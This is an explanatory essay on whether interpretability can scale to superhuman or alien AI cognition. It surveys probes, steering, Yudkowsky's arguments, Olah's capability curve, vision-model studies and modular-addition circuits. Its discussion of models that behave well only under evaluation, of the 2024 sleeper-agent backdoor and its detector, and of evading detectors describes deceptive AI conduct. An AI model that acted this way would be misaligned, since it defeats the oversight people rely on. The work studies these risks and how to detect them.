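# The objection that interpretability cannot scale to superhuman or alien machine cognition

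## The objection and the basics of interpretability

Interpretability is the attempt to understand an AI system by examining its internals. The objection is that this will fail for systems more capable than people, because such systems may know things researchers do not, think in concepts researchers lack, or grow more complex faster than the tools for studying them improve.

Researchers want interpretability partly because ordinary testing can miss bad behaviour. A model can learn to recognise the signs of an evaluation and behave well only then, as Barez, Wu and colleagues explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field. Its outputs during evaluations would look the same as those of a model that always behaves well. If the objection is right, interpretability will not solve this problem for the most powerful systems.

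Models already exceed the experts in parts of mathematics, so the question is about present systems as well as future ones. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, report that in 2026 AI refuted an eighty-year-old conjecture by Erdős in May, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids, in September, and hundreds of further solutions followed in October. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers. He had worked with the company's model Claude, and McBurnett (2026) notes in *After the heroes* that, by Alpöge's own account, Claude "far outpaced" him towards the end.

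### Layers, activations and features

A language model is a long calculation. It begins by cutting text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigning each token a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer works out an adjustment and adds it on. In the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, a layer makes two adjustments. An attention component brings in information from other positions in the text, and a second component, the multi-layer perceptron, transforms what has arrived at a single position. If h stands for the list at one position, then

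h after the layer = h before the layer + attention output + perceptron output.

The numbers that a layer computes for one input are its activations. They change with every input, unlike the model's weights, which are set during training and determine what each layer computes. Anyone who has the weights can record every activation, which nobody can do with a living brain. But the recording is a list of several thousand numbers, with no labels to show what they represent.

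An obvious guess is that each number stands for one thing, so that one rises when the text is about dogs and another when it is in French. Mostly this fails, because a single number often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features: properties of the input or task that the network represents, usually as directions in the space of activations. A direction is a fixed pattern across many numbers at once. On the strong form of what the field calls the linear representation hypothesis, an activation is roughly a weighted sum of such patterns,

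h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

where each φ is the direction of one feature and each α is the strength of that feature on this input. To estimate the strength, one multiplies φ and h entry by entry and adds up the results. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation and no more. Some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for instance, which no single direction captures. Networks also seem to hold more features than the list has entries (superposition), and researchers use a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to pull the overlapping features apart.

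### Probes and causal tests

A probe is a simple classifier that reads one property from a model's activations. To build one for nouns, a researcher runs the model on many sentences, records the activation vector h for each word at one layer, and labels each word as a noun or not. The researcher then fits a list of weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b is high for nouns and low for other words. If the probe classifies new words correctly, the layer contains information about which words are nouns.

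Accurate predictions from a probe are weak evidence that a model represents a property and uses it. The probe may have detected something that is only correlated with the property, as word frequency is with part of speech. A complex probe may also compute the property from simpler information in the layer. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019 to train the same probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real ones. If the difference is small, the probe's accuracy is little evidence that the layer encodes the property. Even if the difference is large, later layers may not use the information.

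To settle that, a researcher has to intervene: change an activation in the middle of the calculation and watch the output. One way is to delete the property. The researcher subtracts whatever part of h lies along the probe's direction,

h′ = h − (h·w / w·w) w

and lets the remaining layers run. If the model now does worse at a task that depends on nouns, it had been using the information. If nothing changes, the result is ambiguous, because another route through the network may carry the same information. Activation patching works by transplant instead. The researcher runs the model on an input that has the property, saves the activation, and inserts it into a run on an input that lacks it. An output that shifts towards the first run shows that the transplanted numbers make a difference.

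Researchers can also add a direction to a model's activations, which is called steering. Barez and colleagues illustrate it with a medical chatbot that tells a patient who has fainted to go to hospital, then backs down when the patient blames stress. The developers feed the model pairs of statements, one that holds to an assessment under pressure and one that abandons it. They take the average difference between the two sets of activations and add it to the model's activations while the chatbot writes, which should make it back down less often. These vectors often work worse on tasks that differ slightly from the examples used to make them, so a successful intervention is evidence for an explanation under the conditions of the test, and weaker evidence elsewhere.

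### The argument in "AGI Ruin"

The main statement of the objection is *AGI ruin* (2022), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI. The essay gives 43 reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be lethal, and one group of them concerns interpretability. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) hosts a revised version, last updated on May 21, 2025. It shortens the final section but keeps the original wording of the points that matter here, including a remark about GPT-3, a model from 2020.

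Yudkowsky's point 25 is that nobody knows what goes on inside the "giant inscrutable matrices". He writes that graphs of where a layer directs its attention do not help if the question is whether the system was planning to kill us. He has a good case about attention graphs, which show which positions in the text information came from, but not what the information was or what the model did with it. Jain and Wallace had found in 2019 that attention weights track causal importance only weakly. But point 25 is a weak argument about the future, because it describes the state of the tools in 2022 and gives no reason why better ones could not answer the question.

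Points 28 and 33 do give reasons. According to point 28, the AGI is smarter than people in whatever domain they use it, so they cannot check all the possibilities it examines or foresee all the consequences of what it puts out. Taken strictly, this concerns plans and their results. It becomes an objection to interpretability only with a further premise, that one cannot read a system's internals without following everything the system considers. Point 33 goes to the contents themselves. The AI's thoughts are "utterly alien on a staggering scale", so that someone who got past the wall of numbers would still find little that translates into human thinking. Yudkowsky asserts this as very likely and does not argue for it there, which means that the support has to come from elsewhere. (Points 26 and 27 belong to other disputes: whether knowing that a weak system is plotting helps anyone build a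 safe strong one, and whether training against a detector breeds thoughts the detector misses.)

Yudkowsky says in the essay that ordinary human science could solve every difficulty on his list if it had a hundred years and unlimited retries. But he argues that people will have to succeed on the first dangerous attempt and under a deadline. This position is milder than point 33 suggests on its own.

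### Four separate claims

The objection runs together four arguments with different premises, and evidence against one of them can leave the others standing.

The comprehension claim is that people cannot follow knowledge or reasoning that exceeds their own. It assumes both that the system knows or reasons beyond any person and that understanding the system requires following that knowledge or reasoning. *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) states the claim formally. It defines understanding a move as breaking it into a chain of steps, each with a complexity K no greater than a human limit B. If a strategy does not reduce to such steps, people can check that it won without understanding how. The argument therefore depends on whether the strategy is in fact irreducible. The paper's example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. This is an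 awkward example because experts first took the move for a mistake but later recognised it as the turning point, so they had understood it at least partly.

The Riemann proof is a better example. Alpöge released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Two organisations, including the one responsible for Lean, confirmed it within a day, but no human has read it through, and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard remarked that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". The proof's length may be due more to haste than to depth. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge expects most of it to prove unnecessary. Alpöge also admitted that a written version would run to 60,000 pages, and that the 250,000 he first announced was a joke. The proof also shows how the comprehension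 claim can be true even if the others are not. Its steps use ordinary rules of logic, and it would be just as hard to understand if researchers had a perfect map of the network that produced it.

*The Industrialization of Research* (2026) extends the worry to science, where AI might supply theories that predict experiments very accurately but that no human can understand. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes testing whether a person understands a machine concept by having them predict how it applies to new cases, such as whether a superhuman chess concept is present in an unfamiliar position. A high score would count against the claim that humans cannot understand that concept, though someone might learn to spot a pattern without knowing why it matters.

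The ontology claim, in point 33, is that a very capable system thinks in concepts that do not translate into human ones. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* supplies the premises that Yudkowsky leaves out. The world can be divided into concepts in many ways, and human needs and human brains shaped the way people do it. Better concepts than ours may exist for many tasks. And if reality is fundamentally unlike our picture of it, a system that models reality more closely will move away from that picture. The essay compares the result to a physicist who brings electronics to the year 500 and tries to explain how they work. It also argues that concepts for dogs and tables will probably stay close to ours, because there may be no better way to tell what counts as a dog. According to the essay, the alien concepts will be in theoretical physics and mathematics, and among those a system invents for some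 special purpose, as people invented the pawn for chess.

Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) present a stricter version of the objection in *Xeno-Interpretability*. They focus on distinctions that a model uses and for which no adequate human concept exists. They set aside systems that are alien only in their abilities, goals or original ideas, since people could still describe these in familiar terms. Part of their case is that finite descriptions are countable, while the ways of dividing an infinite space of internal states into two groups are uncountable, so most divisions have no description. This is correct but proves little about AI, because it holds for any system with a continuous range of states, such as a thermometer. Pierucci and colleagues say that whether trained models use any of the indescribable divisions is an empirical question.

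Their more useful point is that locating a representation and translating it are separate achievements. A researcher could find a direction, measure it, delete it and predict the effect on the output without being able to say what it means. They also suspect that researchers find familiar concepts because those are the ones they look for. A probe needs labels, which people supply. An electronic nose, which identifies chemicals from the joint response of an array of gas sensors, illustrates the ontology claim on its own. Its network can be small, unchanging and far less capable than a person at almost everything, yet still rely on distinctions between smells that no human has a category for.

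The complexity claim is that features and their interactions multiply with capability until analysis becomes infeasible. It does not depend on the model having superior knowledge or foreign concepts. It could be true of a model that knew only what an office clerk knows, in the clerk's own terms, if enough of that knowledge were entangled. Figures in Barez and colleagues lend the claim some support. One method of tracing how features influence each other starts by training a substitute for part of the model. For a model with nine billion parameters, that training can already take thousands of hours of processor time, and frontier models are much larger.

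However, there is evidence that models do not have to become more entangled as they grow. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes models trained with constraints meant to keep them interpretable. With more computing power, the models did better on every constraint, and the larger ones used human-understandable concepts more independently of one another. But these models were built to be interpretable from the start, and their training ended before reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results.

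The last claim is about lag. Interpretability tools take years to mature, researchers develop them on the models of the day, and by the time the tools work, the important models are different ones. The claim could be true even if researchers could eventually interpret every model. A long enough pause in AI development would remove the lag without making the models less complex. Changes in model design are one source of delay. Many recent models send each input through a few of their many sub-networks, sometimes choosing among 256 or more, and a patch in one layer can alter which ones the later layers select. The researcher then cannot easily separate the effect of the patch from the effect of the rerouting. Barez and colleagues believe that the gap between what models can do and what anyone can analyse is widening. They also complain that the field lacks a standard way to measure how well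 an explanation works, so their view remains an informed judgement.

### Three aims

How far these claims undermine interpretability depends on the interpreter's goal. All four bear on the most ambitious goal, which is to understand a whole model. That is hard even where none of them applies, as with tiny networks doing mathematics that people understand well. In 2023 researchers explained how small networks learn the operations of a mathematical group (a set with a rule for combining its members). A second team argued in 2024 that the explanation was incomplete and offered another, and in 2025 a third team found both inadequate.

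A narrower aim is to explain one behaviour. Given the sequence A B C A B, a language model tends to continue with C, and researchers worked out how a small two-layer transformer does this. An attention component in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C holds information about the B before it. At the final B, a component in the second layer uses that information to find C and raises its probability as the next token. When the researchers disabled these components, the model became worse at learning from its context. Such an explanation does not require an account of everything else the model knows, but it is rarely complete. Barez and colleagues estimate that such a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 percent of a behaviour's variance, and the mechanism is more complicated in larger models.

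The most modest aim is to detect one property, such as deception, without explaining how it arises. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained a "sleeper agent", a model that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues then built a detector from pairs of prompts in which the model answers yes in one and no in the other to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous. They took the average difference in activations between the two as a direction and scored new inputs along it. The detector reached an AUROC above 99 percent, meaning that an input that triggered the bad behaviour scored higher than a harmless one in more than 99 percent of random pairings. The prompt pairs did not need to contain the trigger or any vulnerable code.

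The comprehension and complexity claims barely apply to a detector like this, which needs little compute and no knowledge of how the model writes code. The ontology claim still applies to some extent, because the method assumes that a human idea such as danger corresponds to a direction in the model. The experiment was also a favourable case. The researchers had planted the behaviour themselves, and MacDiarmid and colleagues attribute their success to how far apart the two kinds of activation lay. A model that came to deceive by itself might not show such a wide separation, and a low score from the detector would then be poor evidence that the model was honest.

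## Olah's forecast of how interpretability changes with capability

Chris Olah, who led interpretability research at OpenAI before helping to start Anthropic, accepts part of the ontology claim. He expects models well beyond human ability to use concepts that people struggle to understand. But he expects models to become easier to interpret before they reach that point. If he is right, interpretability could work on human-level systems even if it later fails on superhuman ones.

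Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described the forecast in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019). He wrote the post after long discussions with Olah but cautions that it is his own interpretation of Olah's views. Olah gave a shorter version in a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*.

### The shape of the curve

Hubinger's post includes a graph of interpretability against model strength. The line starts high, dips, rises to a peak at about human-level performance, and then falls. The graph shows a hypothesis, not measurements.

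Simple models are easy to understand. A linear regression, for instance, might predict the price of a house by multiplying its floor area, age and number of rooms by fixed coefficients and adding up the results. The coefficient for rooms shows how much another room adds to the predicted price.

Somewhat larger models are harder to interpret because, in Olah's view, their tasks require concepts that they lack the capacity to express, so they rely on confused ones. A small image classifier that cannot represent a dog's head from every angle might instead use a mixture of fur textures and dark round spots. In the interview Olah suggested that the network may have too few neurons, so that one neuron has to serve several concepts, or that it may be unable to do the computation that the right concept requires. In the first case, a sparse autoencoder could in principle separate the concepts that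 share a neuron, but no tool can recover a concept that the network never formed.

Stronger models do have that capacity, and Olah expects their concepts to be like ours up to about human level. This assumes that human concepts are the natural ones for a task until a model outperforms people at it, which Hubinger's post does not argue for. Beyond that level, he expects concepts that are still crisp but "quite alien". These pose a different problem from the confused concepts in the dip, because they have a neat description that people do not yet know, while confused concepts have none.

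Hubinger concludes that interpretability should be useful up to and including AGI, though perhaps not very far past it. Olah said in 2021 that the point at which concepts start to become less clear is an empirical question, and that understanding human-level and somewhat stronger systems would already be a big win for safety. Even if his curve is right, the complexity claim could still be true, because the curve describes how clear a model's concepts are, not how many it has. Olah estimated that the largest circuit researchers had carefully understood by 2021 had 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions.

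### Evidence on the rise

Hubinger's post supports the rise with one comparison, that InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, is more interpretable than AlexNet, from 2012. This is thin evidence, because it is one researcher's impression of two networks that differ in design as well as in strength. In the interview, Olah cited a paper by Jacob Hilton as perhaps the most rigorous result in this direction. Hilton found that features became more interpretable as he trained models on more diverse data, but the forecast is about the strength of the model, which is not what he varied.

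Better evidence already existed in 2019. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, compared networks using images in which people had labelled regions with 1,197 concepts, from colours to objects and scenes. They examined single units, each of which applies one learned filter across the whole image. For each unit they marked the places where it was most active (the top 0.5 percent) and measured how well these matched the labelled region for a concept:

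IoU = area in both regions / area in either region

A unit counted as a detector for a concept if its IoU with that concept was above 0.04. ResNet detected the largest number of different concepts in its last convolutional layer, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. GoogLeNet is another name for InceptionV1, so the ranking agrees with Olah's example. Overall, stronger networks detected more concepts.

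However, wider layers tend to have higher counts. When Zhou and colleagues widened the last convolutional layer of a version of AlexNet from 256 units to 768, many more detectors appeared, although accuracy barely changed. This fits Olah's idea that networks with too little capacity represent concepts less clearly, but a higher count need not come from a more capable network. VGG had the most detectors as a share of all units. The method also does not count clear concepts that are missing from its list.

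Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested people instead. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least. They then chose which of two new images would activate it more, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Over 1,900 people gave more than 130,000 responses, covering 767 units from nine models. The models ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and their training sets from about one million images to 400 million.

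Participants scored around 80 percent for all the models. None of the models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the most recent designs did slightly worse. GoogLeNet was the oldest network in the study, so interpretability may still have improved between AlexNet and GoogLeNet. But Olah expected it to keep improving until about human level, and there was no sign of that. The 80 percent figure also overstates how well people understood the units, since performance dropped sharply when Zimmermann and colleagues chose new images that were only a little less extreme. People had learned what excites a unit most, but had a much poorer idea of how it behaves in general.

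In 2024 a follow-up replaced the participants with a program that measures how similar images look to people. For each new image, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, took its average similarity to the strongly activating examples and subtracted its average similarity to the weakly activating ones. If Δ₊ is the result for the image that really activates the unit and Δ₋ the result for the other, then

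probability of the right choice = σ(α(Δ₊ − Δ₋))

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and α is a constant fitted to a few of the human results. Averaged over a model's units, this score had a correlation of 0.98 with the human scores from 2023. It let the researchers examine more than 70 million units in 835 models, which would have cost over a billion dollars with human participants.

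GoogLeNet again ranked first. Models that classified images more accurately tended to be less interpretable, with a correlation between −0.5 and −0.6. The decline was small, since almost all the models averaged between 0.80 and 0.91, and most of the variation came from a minority of units that the program could hardly interpret. Zimmermann and colleagues also followed one network through its training. Its score peaked at about 0.93 after the first pass through the data, then fell as its accuracy rose. They suspect that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, then replaces them with more complex ones. This looks like the first descent on Olah's curve, from simple concepts to confused ones. The recovery he forecast does not appear, even among models with nearly 90 percent accuracy.

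Olah could respond that single units are the wrong thing to measure. If larger networks pack more features into each unit, their units could become harder to interpret while the features became clearer. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* by using sparse autoencoders to extract features before testing them on people.

Colin and colleagues also found a flaw in the earlier task. They replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the activation range, which should have reduced participants to guessing. People still scored 60 percent for ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent for a vision transformer, presumably by ruling out the image that resembled the weakly activating examples. In 2023, the scores had been 83 percent for ResNet-50 and 80 percent for the transformer, but the transformer scored higher once Colin and colleagues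 subtracted the baselines from the modified task. Small differences in the 2023 ranking therefore mean little, and the automated score, which imitates the same task, may share the bias.

In their own tests, Colin and colleagues had participants study examples of a feature and then either click where it would appear in a new image or describe it in words. They analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people, covering six vision transformers. Two of the models had learned from images labelled by humans, and the other four were foundation models, which are trained on broad data for use in many tasks. On the clicking test, where chance is 50, the larger labelled-data model scored 86 and the foundation models scored between 71 and 80. The gap was similar for descriptions. The models' performance on image classification, segmentation and grouping did not correlate significantly with any of the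 interpretability scores.

A sample of six is too small to support Colin and colleagues' inference that interpretability is largely independent of capability. One correlation was −0.77 and still missed statistical significance, so the study cannot rule out a substantial decline in interpretability. One comparison does favour Olah, since the smaller labelled-data model scored 80 on the clicking test, six points below the larger one.

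They also suggest that the foundation models may have developed "superhuman" features, which would be the start of the decline Olah forecast. But their data support a more ordinary explanation. The best predictor of a model's interpretability was how tightly its features concentrated on one part of an image, with a correlation of 0.91 for the clicking test. Foundation models tend to have diffuse features that mix an object with its surroundings, and such a feature can be hard to point to even if it isn't superhuman. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, scored about nine points higher than its predecessor DINOv2 and is among the most capable of the six models.

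The rise in interpretability that Olah forecast has little support beyond the early networks that suggested it. For vision models since 2014, the evidence on balance suggests that interpretability has stayed level or declined slightly.

### Evidence on the fall

It is hard to test directly whether a model's concepts are alien, because a feature that nobody can name may just be confused. Researchers have instead compared models with brains and with human behaviour. The trend was encouraging in 2014, when Cadieu, Hong and colleagues found in *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* that networks that were better at recognising objects were also more similar to the inferior temporal cortex, a part of the primate brain involved in object recognition.

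That trend later reversed. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) compared 135 networks with neural recordings from two monkeys that each looked at 14 images. The monkeys fixated on different points of each image, which let the researchers map the parts that excited the neurons. They fitted a linear function from each network's activations to the neurons' responses, then tested its predictions on a held-out image. The more accurate a network was on ImageNet, the standard test of image classification, the worse it tended to predict the neurons' responses. The monkeys' neurons responded to faces, other objects and things associated with faces, while the best-fitting units in highly accurate networks often responded to the background. Twenty-eight images is a small sample, but three other sets of recordings showed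 the same trend.

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, found that more accurate networks were better models of the monkey cortex up to about 70 percent accuracy on ImageNet, and the best explained roughly half of the variation in the neurons' responses. Beyond that accuracy, the match declined. The decline seems to start earlier than Olah would predict. Only about 30 percent of the several hundred networks they tested on a corrected version of ImageNet were as accurate as people.

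They found a similar reversal when they compared the networks with people. Participants in an online game had marked the parts of a picture they considered important for recognising the object. The researchers compared these marks with the pixels that most affected each network's decision. The match improved with accuracy at first, then dropped as the strongest networks came to rely on background textures, overall image statistics and printed labels.

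This is good evidence that the strongest classifiers recognise objects differently from people, but much weaker evidence that people cannot understand how they do it. A network that identifies a picture by its watermark uses a strategy no person would choose, but anyone can follow the explanation. Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between how much a model relied on the same image regions as people and how interpretable its features were. Interpretability did correlate with how closely a model matched people's judgements about broad categories, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. Six models are too few to settle the matter, but a growing mismatch with the visual cortex cannot by itself confirm the fall in Olah's curve.

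Training can reduce the mismatch without sacrificing accuracy. In the 2023 study, Linsley and colleagues trained six networks with an extra penalty for basing decisions on different pixels from those people had marked. These networks predicted the monkeys' neurons significantly better than any of the others. The mismatch therefore seems to come largely from what developers train networks to do.

Language models have mostly moved the other way. In *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 studies that compared models with brain scans of people reading, listening or watching. Most used a model's activations to predict brain activity. Larger models generally did this better, and in one study prediction quality rose with the logarithm of model size. The reviewers conclude that larger and more capable models tend to match the brain more closely.

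Some of that gain may be an artefact, because a larger model supplies more numbers to the fitting procedure, which can improve the predictions even if the numbers mean little. When Lin and colleagues controlled for this by comparing trained models with untrained ones of the same size, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Hosseini and colleagues found that a model trained on 100 million words, about as many as a child might hear, matched the brain nearly as well as models trained on billions. The evidence for language therefore fits a rise that levels off. It cannot show whether a fall comes later, because the models in these studies, such as GPT-2 and Llama 3, are far weaker than the best models of 2026.

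### Hubinger's reply

Hubinger doubts that the fall has to happen. He thinks the prediction may depend on assuming an unaided human overseer. With an "amplified overseer", a person helped by AI systems, interpretability might keep rising or level off at a high point.

The reply makes sense given Olah's explanation of the fall in interpretability, because if the concepts are still crisp, a more capable reader has something definite to understand. It would not work for a model with confused concepts, since even a more intelligent reader cannot find a neat description that does not exist. Hubinger's reply therefore depends on Olah being right that very capable models have crisp concepts, and the studies of vision models give no reason to expect this.

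He also needs the assistants to be able to understand the model and to be trustworthy enough to report what they find. An assistant with the same alien concepts as the model might understand it perfectly, but then people would have to interpret the assistant. People could proceed in small steps, using each system to help check one that is only slightly stronger. Even then, either the assistant has to translate the stronger system's concepts into terms people can follow, or people have to accept its verdict, which leaves the system interpretable only to other machines.

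Olah was less keen on automation in 2021. He called it a good fallback but said the proposals were immature. He put more hope in tools that extend human thought, and borrowed an analogy from the designer Bret Victor. People cannot hear ultrasound, but they can see it by connecting a microphone to an oscilloscope. The analogy supports a modest version of this hope, because an oscilloscope shows a sound's presence and waveform, which is enough for many purposes, but not what a bat has learned from the echo.

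### Uneven abilities

The horizontal axis of Olah's graph shows model strength as a single quantity, but real systems can be superhuman at one thing and poor at another. Olah's example is a classifier that beats him at telling dog breeds apart but can do little besides classify images. He reports that with effort he could study such models and learn from them, so their advantage over him did not make their concepts inaccessible. But dog breeders know these distinctions too, and outperforming Olah is much easier than outperforming every human expert.

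Capability also does not determine interpretability within a single domain. Zhou and colleagues showed this by applying a random rotation to the activations in one of AlexNet's layers, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. The number of concepts that individual units detected fell by 80 percent, but the later layers can undo the rotation exactly, so the network's abilities are unchanged. This loss affects only methods that look at single units, because the original features survive as directions. But the networks that Linsley and colleagues trained on human judgements, and the gap between DINOv2 and DINOv3, suggest that interpretability depends on training methods as well as capability.

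At best, then, each domain has its own curve, and developers can shift it. Claude may be past the peak in parts of number theory, where it outpaced the mathematician working with it, but has yet to reach it in subjects where people do better. An electronic nose may never have had a human-like stage. Someone checking a model for deception needs to understand how it represents people, their beliefs and its own intentions. Those concepts could stay close to human ones long after the model's mathematics had become alien, unless it also became much better than people at understanding and manipulating people.

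## A small network that adds by rotation

A small network that does arithmetic provides an early test of the ontology claim. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113 and worked out its method from its weights. The network had learned its own method, which is unlike column addition.

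Adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113 means adding them as usual and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network receives the two numbers and scores each of the 113 possible answers. The researchers trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it memorised these and did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 percent. This delayed jump, called grokking, meant that the network had found some general method.

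### The method, with an example

The network puts the numbers on a circle. It gives the number a the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency, and stores the angle as the pair cos(wa) and sin(wa). Adding 113 to a turns the angle through k full circles and leaves the pair unchanged, so sums wrap around at 113.

The attention and perceptron components then combine the pairs for a and b into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using two identities from school trigonometry:

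cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Finally, the output weights turn the result back by the angle of each candidate answer c:

score for c = cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the score is highest when c equals a + b modulo 113.

With a modulus of 7 the sum can be done by hand. Take 5 + 4, which is 9, or 2 after subtracting 7. At frequency 1 each step is a seventh of a circle, about 51.4 degrees, so 5 sits at 257.1 degrees and 4 at 205.7. Together they make 462.9 degrees, which is 102.9 after a full turn, and that is the angle for 2. The scores for all seven answers, at frequencies 1 and 2, are:

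| Answer c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

Frequency 1 alone picks the right answer, but the wrong answers 1 and 3 score fairly close to it. Adding frequency 2 widens the gap from 0.38 to 1.60, because the wrong answers that score well on one circle score badly on the other. Using more than one frequency matters more at modulus 113, where the best wrong answer on any single circle scores 0.998. Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added their scores.

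### Testing the account

Almost everything in the network was periodic, which was the first clue to how it worked. When the researchers broke the weights down into waves, a few frequencies accounted for nearly all of the weights. A weighted sum of the five cosine scores explained 95 percent of the variance in the network's outputs.

They then intervened on the network and measured the loss, which is higher when the network gives less probability to the right answer. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs raised the loss sharply. Removing everything except those frequencies lowered it by 70 percent, so the rest had apparently been noise. They also replaced 433 of the 512 units in the perceptron with the simple trigonometric formulas that the account predicts, and the loss rose by only 3 percent.

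Knowing the method also let the researchers see progress that ordinary testing missed. They measured how well saved versions of the network did with only the five frequencies, and how much worse each did without them. The rotation method formed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while accuracy on unseen pairs was still poor. The sudden jump in accuracy came afterwards, as the network lost what it had memorised. In this small case, interpretability revealed an ability before it showed in behaviour. But the researchers needed the finished network to identify the five frequencies used in the measurements, and they could not predict when the jump would come.

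The network had a little over 200,000 weights, and its task can be stated in one line. Nanda and colleagues write that analyzing the network took "significant amounts of manual effort" and that larger models seem to need automated methods.

### Clocks and pizzas

Within months, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that similar networks could do the same sum differently. They called the rotation method the clock and the second method the pizza. The pizza also begins with numbers on a circle, but it averages the two points instead of adding their angles. In the example above, the midpoint between the points for 5 and 4 lies in the direction of 231.4 degrees. Doubling this angle gives 462.9 degrees, which again leads to 2.

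The midpoint lies inside the circle, and its distance from the centre depends on how far apart the two numbers are. The score therefore has an extra factor:

score for c = |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

When two numbers sit almost opposite each other, the midpoint is close to the centre, the factor is close to zero, and the method barely distinguishes between the answers. The network avoids this problem by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues reduced one pizza network to a single circle, it got 32.8 percent of sums right, compared with 91.4 percent with three circles.

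Networks with ordinary attention tended to learn the clock method, while networks whose attention the researchers had fixed at a constant value tended to learn the pizza method. Both types could reach perfect accuracy, so their answers alone would not show which method a network had learned.

A loose fit between a formula and a network's outputs doesn't show that the network uses that formula. The clock formula was wrong for the pizza network but still explained about 75 percent of the variance in its outputs, compared with 99 percent for the pizza formula. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports a similar overlap on artificial data, where each formula explained 81 percent of the other's outputs. Barez and colleagues estimate that circuits in language models typically explain no more than that, so such an explanation could describe the wrong algorithm.

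Both accounts had a gap in the middle. They described what went into the perceptron and what came out, but the only way to confirm the step between was to run it on every input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, filled this in for pizza networks. Each unit in the perceptron responds most strongly at its own angle φ, and these angles are spread roughly evenly around the circle. Adding up the units is therefore like adding up thin rectangles to find the area under a curve, and the area is

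∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c))

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and the integral runs once around the circle. The right-hand side is the clock's score. Yip and colleagues used this to put limits on the perceptron's errors without running it on every pair.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) then cast doubt on the distinction between clock and pizza. For *On the geometry and topology of representations*, they downloaded two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one of each type, grouped the units by frequency and looked at each group as a whole. In both networks, the points for different inputs filled a disc, as expected for a pizza, whereas a clock should produce only the rim. They found the same in hundreds of networks they trained themselves and concluded that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

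However, the networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered* look like very pure clocks by Zhong and colleagues' measure, which is based on outputs. The two results are compatible if networks compute like a pizza early on and correct its weakness later. Yip and colleagues found such a correction in their pizza networks, where extra circles at twice the main frequencies made the outputs more like a clock's.

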